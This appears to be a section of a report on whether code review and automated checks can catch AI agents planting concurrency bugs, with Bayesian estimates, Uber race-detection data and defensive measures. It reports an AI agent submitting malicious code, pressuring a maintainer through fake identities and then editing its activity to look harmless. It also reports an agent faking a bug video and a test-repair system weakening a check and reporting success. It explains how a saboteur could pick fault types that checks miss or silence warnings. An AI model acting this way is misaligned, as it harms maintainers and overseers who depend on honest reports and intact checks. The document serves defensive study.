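The suspicion was reasonable, as the Bayes calculation shows. Suppose the earlier deception had led the developers to raise their prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If a bad patch is ten times as likely from a saboteur as from an honest author, one such patch raises the probability of sabotage to 53 percent. The same patch from a stranger, with the original prior, would raise it to only 1 percent. Developers can therefore reach a verdict based on an author's reputation before anyone reads the code, and in this case they were wrong.

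Re-reviewing the university's 435 commits also took a lot of work. Ninety-five people helped, according to slides from a talk at Kernel Recipes (2025), a conference for kernel developers. They found that 349 commits were correct and 39 needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed another 25, so roughly 15 percent of the commits had been faulty. The university said that all its patches from before the experiment were sincere attempts to fix bugs, and Cook (2021), replying as a member of the board, accepted this and thanked the researchers for the work.

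Honest contributors had submitted dozens of faulty commits, and one commit intended as sabotage had turned out to be correct. The Technical Advisory Board sensibly set out to remove flawed patches "regardless of intent", so it could repair the code without first judging anyone's motives.

### An AI agent that submitted malicious code

The most detailed public case involving AI comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AI agents attempted a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting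 incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project in late July 2026 and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

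The agent's other actions revealed its bad intent here, so nobody had to infer it from a subtle fault. AISI's security staff first noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. The team then went through the records of every run and found the invented identities. They also found that when someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. An author who has made an honest mistake has little reason to do either.

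A planted race might involve no such behavior, because the agent would only have to do its assigned job and include a plausible error. AISI has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar incidents, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Such a search can pick out fake accounts and messages to strangers, but a race in the agent's code would look like any other bug.

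### What an agent's written reasoning can prove

Current models usually write out some reasoning before they act, so investigators can read what an agent appeared to be thinking, which they can't do with a human programmer. If an agent wrote that it was leaving out a lock to cause a failure, that would nearly settle the question. Finding no such passage is weaker evidence that the bug was an honest mistake. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a saboteur's written reasoning reveals the plan half the time. If investigators start from the 9 percent in the earlier example and find nothing incriminating, the probability of sabotage falls only to about 5 percent.

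*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be even more careful. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's actions and explanations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

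A model's written reasoning can be an excuse for an action as well as an explanation of it. Someone who read only the reasoning might conclude that the agent was honestly mistaken about where it was. Its answers to direct questions make that less plausible, but they don't prove that it had the same knowledge in mind when it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. AISI called its own evidence on whether the agent knew its actions were real "a mixed picture".

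Anthropic found something similar when it investigated other incidents involving its models, including one in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public library of Python software. It describes two recurring problems: biased reasoning, in which Claude ignored or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

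An agent can also be reckless, which is neither clearly sabotage nor clearly an honest mistake. By AISI's account, Mythos 5 attacked the project as a means of finishing its exercise. The equivalent for a race would be an agent that ignores a race detector's warning because the tests pass, then reports that the work is done. The Bayes calculation would have to include recklessness as a third possibility with its own prior, and recklessness may well be more common than sabotage.

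The logs could help to separate the three by showing whether the agent saw the warning, what it did next, and whether it told anyone. An agent that never ran a detector may not have known about the race. One that saw the warning and left it out of its report knew that something might be wrong, but it could still have acted out of haste.

Investigators can also repeat the situation, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, which is impossible with a human suspect. They could give the model the same programming task 100 times and count how often the same race appears. If it appears in 30 of the runs, the model probably has trouble with that kind of code. But a model that sabotaged the task every time could also produce a high count, so they would need to run versions of the task where the fault could do no damage. A race that appeared only when it could cause harm would be much harder to explain as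 a mistake.

The published accounts of these incidents are evidence that agents will sometimes submit harmful code, but none describes an AI deliberately planting a race or other concurrency bug. The number of known cases would be a poor measure of the danger, because a planted race that passed for a mistake would be recorded as a mistake.

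## How far can oversight rely on code review for concurrent code?

Some proposed safeguards have a trusted model or person review code written by an untrusted AI. Reviewers of concurrent code need help from other checks, such as race detectors and tests, because people and AI models both overlook an unknown number of races. How much these checks add depends partly on how good they are and partly on whether they catch the faults that reviewers miss.

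### What three checks miss together

Suppose that reviewers miss 40 percent of concurrency bugs, a race detector misses 50 percent, and the tests miss 50 percent. If the three checks are independent, the share of bugs that gets past all of them is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

so 10 bugs in 100 get through. But the 40 bugs that the reviewers miss could all be among the 50 that the detector misses and also among the 50 that the tests miss. In that case all 40 get through, and the detector and the tests have added nothing.

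Real checks probably fall in between. Some evidence comes from the related task of repairing flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI models on the same 295 flaky tests from Uber. OpenAI's o1 failed to repair 101 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair 122. If the failures had been independent, both models would have failed on about 42 tests (14 percent), but both failed on 72 (24 percent). Problems that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the other, so a second AI reviewer may add less than its own detection rate suggests.

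A second tool may catch nothing new if it looks for the same kind of bug as the first. Static and dynamic race detectors, for example, both search only for data races. If half of a program's concurrency bugs contain no data race, two perfect detectors together miss that half, just as one would. A better second check would be to test for wrong results under controlled scheduling.

### Why rates for accidental bugs don't carry over

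Published detection rates are averages over the mistakes that honest programmers made. A check might catch 90 percent of one kind of fault and 10 percent of another. If 80 percent of accidental faults are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the check catches 74 percent of them. An author who intends harm has no reason to keep to that mix, and if all the planted faults were of the second kind, the check would catch 10 percent of them.

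The assumption of independence also becomes less safe, because a saboteur who knows which checks the team runs can take all of them into account, whereas an honest programmer's mistakes don't depend on the checks. Each check's own miss rate may rise too, so the 10 percent in the first calculation could become 40 percent or more. A team guarding against sabotage should therefore measure its checks separately for each kind of fault and plan around the worst result instead of the average.

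A saboteur is less likely to succeed if it needs several faults to get past review. If five faults each independently have a 40 percent chance of getting through, the chance that all five do is about 1 percent. But this only helps if someone notices the pattern in the faults that are caught. A team that treats each one as an ordinary bug will fix it and give the agent its next task, which lets the agent try again.

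### Race detection at Uber

Uber has published unusually detailed figures on what a race detector finds in a large company's code. It writes most of its services in Go, a language from Google that makes it very easy to start new lightweight threads, called goroutines. *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (Chabbi and Ramanathan, 2022) describes how Uber began running its more than 100,000 unit tests every day with Go's built-in race detector, which uses ThreadSanitizer, in April 2021.

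In about six months the system found around 2,000 data races in 46 million lines of code, and 210 engineers fixed 1,011 of them. Most of these races had presumably passed code review.

Chabbi and Ramanathan considered blocking any change in which the detector found a race, but decided against it at the time. The detector might miss a race in the change that introduced it and report it during a later, unrelated change, which would hold up the wrong person. It also slowed testing, so that 95 percent of test runs finished within about 100 minutes instead of 25. The code already contained thousands of races, so developers would constantly have run into other people's. The researchers also rejected non-blocking warnings because they expected developers to ignore them.

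Uber instead filed a bug report for each race after it entered the code. This worked well while the researchers were urging their colleagues to fix the races, but the number of open reports rose again when the urging stopped. The researchers concluded that checking changes before they enter the code would do more good.

*DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Uber had recently started to block changes in which the detector finds a new race, even though this sometimes holds up a harmless change that merely exposed an old one. When the author is untrusted, this is much better than a bug report that arrives after the code is in use.

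By then the system had found more than 8,000 races in three years, and was still finding 5 to 15 a day in a codebase that received about 1,500 changes a day. That is roughly one race for every 100 to 300 changes. The true rate of mistakes could be lower, because several reports may share a cause and some concern older code, or higher, because the detector misses some concurrency bugs.

### AI that repairs races

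Uber's engineers could not keep up with the reports of data races, partly because a typical race took 11 days to fix. Behrang and colleagues therefore built Dr.Fix, which uses a language model to write the fixes.

Dr.Fix starts from the detector's report and collects the code around the two conflicting accesses. It reduces this code to a skeleton that keeps only the parts related to concurrency and the variables involved in the race. It then searches 272 earlier repairs by Uber's experts for the one with the most similar skeleton, and shows the model that example along with the new race. If the model's patch compiles, Dr.Fix runs the tests of the changed packages 1,000 times. The engineers responsible for the code then review any patch that passes.

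Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced patches for 224 of 404 races (55 percent), and engineers accepted 193 of them. These tickets closed in three days on average instead of 11, although some of the difference may be because Dr.Fix succeeded on the easier races.

In a separate test on 403 old races, Behrang and colleagues measured how much the examples helped:

| Model and help | Races repaired |
|---|---|
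| GPT-4o, no example | 47% |
| GPT-4o, example with the most similar text | 50% |
| GPT-4o, example with the most similar skeleton | 66% |
| o1-preview, example with the most similar skeleton | 73% |

These figures count patches that passed the automatic tests, whether or not an engineer would have accepted them. Both models are from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

Some patches passed 1,000 runs, but engineers still rejected them as incorrect. A patch can stop the detector's warnings without fixing the underlying bug, so faster repair doesn't remove the need for review. If the repair model is also untrusted, its patches need the same checks as any other code, and they change the kind of code in which mistakes are hardest to see.

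Newer work extends AI repair beyond data races. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines GPT-4 with the model checker Java Pathfinder. Java Pathfinder finds an order of steps that fails, GPT-4 proposes a repair, and the cycle repeats until the checker finds no more failures or the attempts run out. The system fixed 29 of 33 bugs that were not deadlocks, most of them atomicity violations, and 4 of 10 deadlocks. However, the researchers left out programs whose bugs Java Pathfinder could not find, so the results don't cover the faults that are hardest to detect.

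### Flaky tests

A race can make a test flaky, because the test fails only when the threads run in a bad order. But tests are also flaky for many harmless reasons, such as a slow network or results that arrive in a different order than the test expects. Developers see so many of these false alarms that they may dismiss a failure caused by a race.

When a test at Google went from passing to failing after a change was merged, the cause was flakiness rather than the change in 84 percent of cases, according to an older figure cited in *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026). *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) found that developers reran 3.2 percent of builds on a service that automatically builds and tests code on GitHub, and that about two-thirds of the rerun builds were flaky.

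Concurrency is one of the main causes. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, studied 559 reports of flaky tests that developers of the SAP HANA database had fixed:

| Cause | Unit tests | System tests | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | 39% | 19% | 23% |
| Time limit exceeded | 7% | 18% | 16% |
| Defect in the database itself | 1% | 8% | 6% |

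The figure in the last row may be too low because AI models gave each report a single label, so a race in the database could have been labeled "concurrency" instead. Li, Behrang and colleagues attributed 72 of 197 repaired flaky tests at Uber (37 percent) to the unpredictable order in which threads run. About 13 percent of those 72 involved an atomicity violation.

The usual response to a failed test is to run it again and accept the change if it passes once, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026). SAP HANA's test system reruns a failed test three times. With that rule, a fault blocks a change only if the test fails four times in a row:

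| How often the fault makes the test fail | Change blocked without reruns | Change blocked with three reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of runs | 1% | 0.000001% |
| 10% of runs | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% of runs | 50% | 6% |
| 90% of runs | 90% | 66% |

The table assumes that runs are independent, but real reruns may be correlated. Even so, the rule nearly eliminates an ordinary test's small chance of stopping a rare race. It also lets a pass outweigh a failure, although the failure is more informative. A pass shows that one order of the threads' steps was safe, which was probably never in doubt, while a failure shows that something can go wrong in either the program or the test.

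An honest team has good reason to rerun failed tests, since it can't stop work for every false alarm, but it can still record every failure. The team can then see whether a test that used to fail twice in 1,000 runs started to fail 20 times in 1,000 after a particular change. That increase would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and it would point to the change even if every rerun eventually passed.

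Finding the cause of a test failure may still be difficult. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) could identify the cause for only 42 percent of a set of flaky end-to-end tests, which test a whole program at once, even with both the tests' code and the logs. At Uber, 28 percent of the flaky tests that Li, Behrang and colleagues tried to repair did not fail again in at least 1,000 runs, so the first failure may be the only evidence available for those tests.

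Ignoring flaky tests also tends to make the problem worse. In *its broken not flaky*, a developer describes two test suites in which people kept rerunning failed tests until starting over seemed like the best option.

### What coding agents do with flaky tests

Coding agents can help with flaky tests, but evidence from 2025 and 2026 also shows them skipping or weakening tests. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (October 2026) describes an agent at Google that proposes repairs when a developer's change fails a test. The agent skips tests already known to be flaky, which avoids pointless repairs but also means it won't investigate a race that shows up only in such a test.

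Uber's FlakyGuard repairs flaky tests, but its instructions allow it to change only the test, not the program. Over six months, it tried to repair 1,115 tests. It reproduced the failure in 798 of them and produced repairs for 380, of which developers accepted 197. If the fault is in the program, the tool can't fix it and can only stop the failure by making the test less demanding. A handful of the repairs did change what a test checked, for example by removing a check, and developers rejected them.

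A less closely supervised system may accept such a change. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes one such system, which tested a user interface and repaired its own failing tests. In one group of tests, it replaced a check for a specific value with one that accepts almost any value, then reported success. Nothing here suggests bad intent. The system had to make the tests pass, and it had no reliable way to tell a real repair from a superficial one.

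Agents also write many of the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared about 180,000 test files written by agents with 25,000 written by people. The agents' files had an average of 0.41 patterns that often make tests flaky, compared with 0.30 in the people's files. The difference came mostly from file access and unpredictable values such as random numbers. The main comparison counted patterns in the code, so it doesn't show how often the tests failed. But if agents add more harmless flakiness, failures from real races will be harder to pick out.

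AI may also help developers deal with test failures. Developers on a project at the software consultancy thoughtbot had set aside a group of flaky tests for several years, and several of them had spent a week at a time trying to fix the problem. *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt* reports that with AI's help, the tests returned to regular use and stopped causing failures. *Putting Claude up against our test suite* describes another developer's practice of sending every test failure to Claude, which proposes a fix or summarizes its findings before an engineer looks at the failure. This could mean that someone investigates failures that people used to ignore. If an untrusted agent wrote the code, though, a different model or a person should make the final decision that a failure is harmless.

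### Choosing defenses

The measures that a team can add to review differ in what they cover and what they cost:

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less shared data | Fewer places where a race can occur | Races in the code that still shares data | Redesign, and sometimes slower programs |
| A language such as Rust | No data races outside code marked unsafe | Deadlocks and other race conditions | Rewriting code and retraining people |
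| A race detector on every change | Warnings of data races in code that the tests run | Untested code and other race conditions | Much slower tests, and some blocked harmless changes |
| Controlled scheduling | Failures in rare orders, with a recording | Wrong results that no test checks for | Computing time and better tests |
| Tests and suppression rules that the author can't change | Results that the author can't quietly weaken | Anything the tests don't cover | Delays when an honest change needs new tests |
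| Reviewers told to look for races | Attention to timing | Faults that depend on code the reviewer hasn't seen | More false alarms and less time for other faults |

Sharing less data between threads helps every other measure, because it leaves less code to check. According to Behrang and colleagues' figures, about a tenth of Uber's Go code, not counting tests, is in files that use concurrency features. A team could require extra review for changes to these files, and for any change that introduces threads into a file that had none. This would miss some bugs, since a file without threads can contain data that threads elsewhere use. Removing concurrency can also make a program slower. Behrang and colleagues examined races that Dr.Fix couldn't repair and found that engineers had solved 19 percent of them by changing, reducing or removing parallel work.

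Controlled scheduling is easiest to justify for small, critical parts, such as the code that moves money. Someone other than the agent should write, or at least approve, the tests run under it.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a developer describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex to show that a particular change had caused a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When the developer tried to reproduce the bug by hand, they discovered that Codex had faked the video in an artificial browser environment. An agent's report that it ran a race detector and found nothing could also be false, but a team can avoid relying on it by running the detector itself.

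Suppression rules, which tell a detector to ignore a certain warning or piece of code, need similar protection. Teams need them because detectors raise false alarms, but an agent that can add its own rules can silence a correct warning. Someone else should approve each new rule and record the reason for it. Labeling a test as flaky should require the same steps, because it often has the same effect.

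Telling reviewers to look for races is easy, but the wording seems to matter. When Li, Yi and colleagues replaced their detailed instructions with a simple request to say whether the program had any concurrency bugs and fix them, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76 to 58 percent. Removing irrelevant code helped about as much, since the rate was 62 percent when GPT-4 got the detailed instructions with the full program. An AI reviewer may therefore do better with a focused question and the relevant code from several files than with a general warning and the whole codebase.

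### The case for spending the effort elsewhere

A critic could reasonably argue that most of this effort would do more good if spent on more common faults. Concurrency problems made up less than 1 percent of the problems that Tufano and colleagues collected from AI-written code, and reviewers in Chromium OS missed most of the access control faults in the sample. Reviewers who spend time checking thread timing have less time to look for those faults. A saboteur might also prefer a fault that works reliably.

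Li, Yi and colleagues cite studies that found most data races to be benign. Uber's experience partly supports this, since the company kept operating with about 1,000 known races unfixed.

But a few races can do a lot of damage. Chabbi and Ramanathan write that data races repeatedly caused outages at Uber, some of which stopped important customer services for hours. Uber built its detection system because of accidents like these, not out of concern about sabotage, and a company with similar problems could justify building one for the same reason.

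The critic's argument is also weaker against measures that help with faults of all kinds, such as recording every test failure and stopping agents from weakening tests or silencing warnings. A team whose agents mostly build web forms on a database that does the locking could reasonably adopt only those measures. Controlled scheduling and separate reviews for races make more sense for a payment system or a device driver, where much of the code shares data and even a rare failure can do serious damage.
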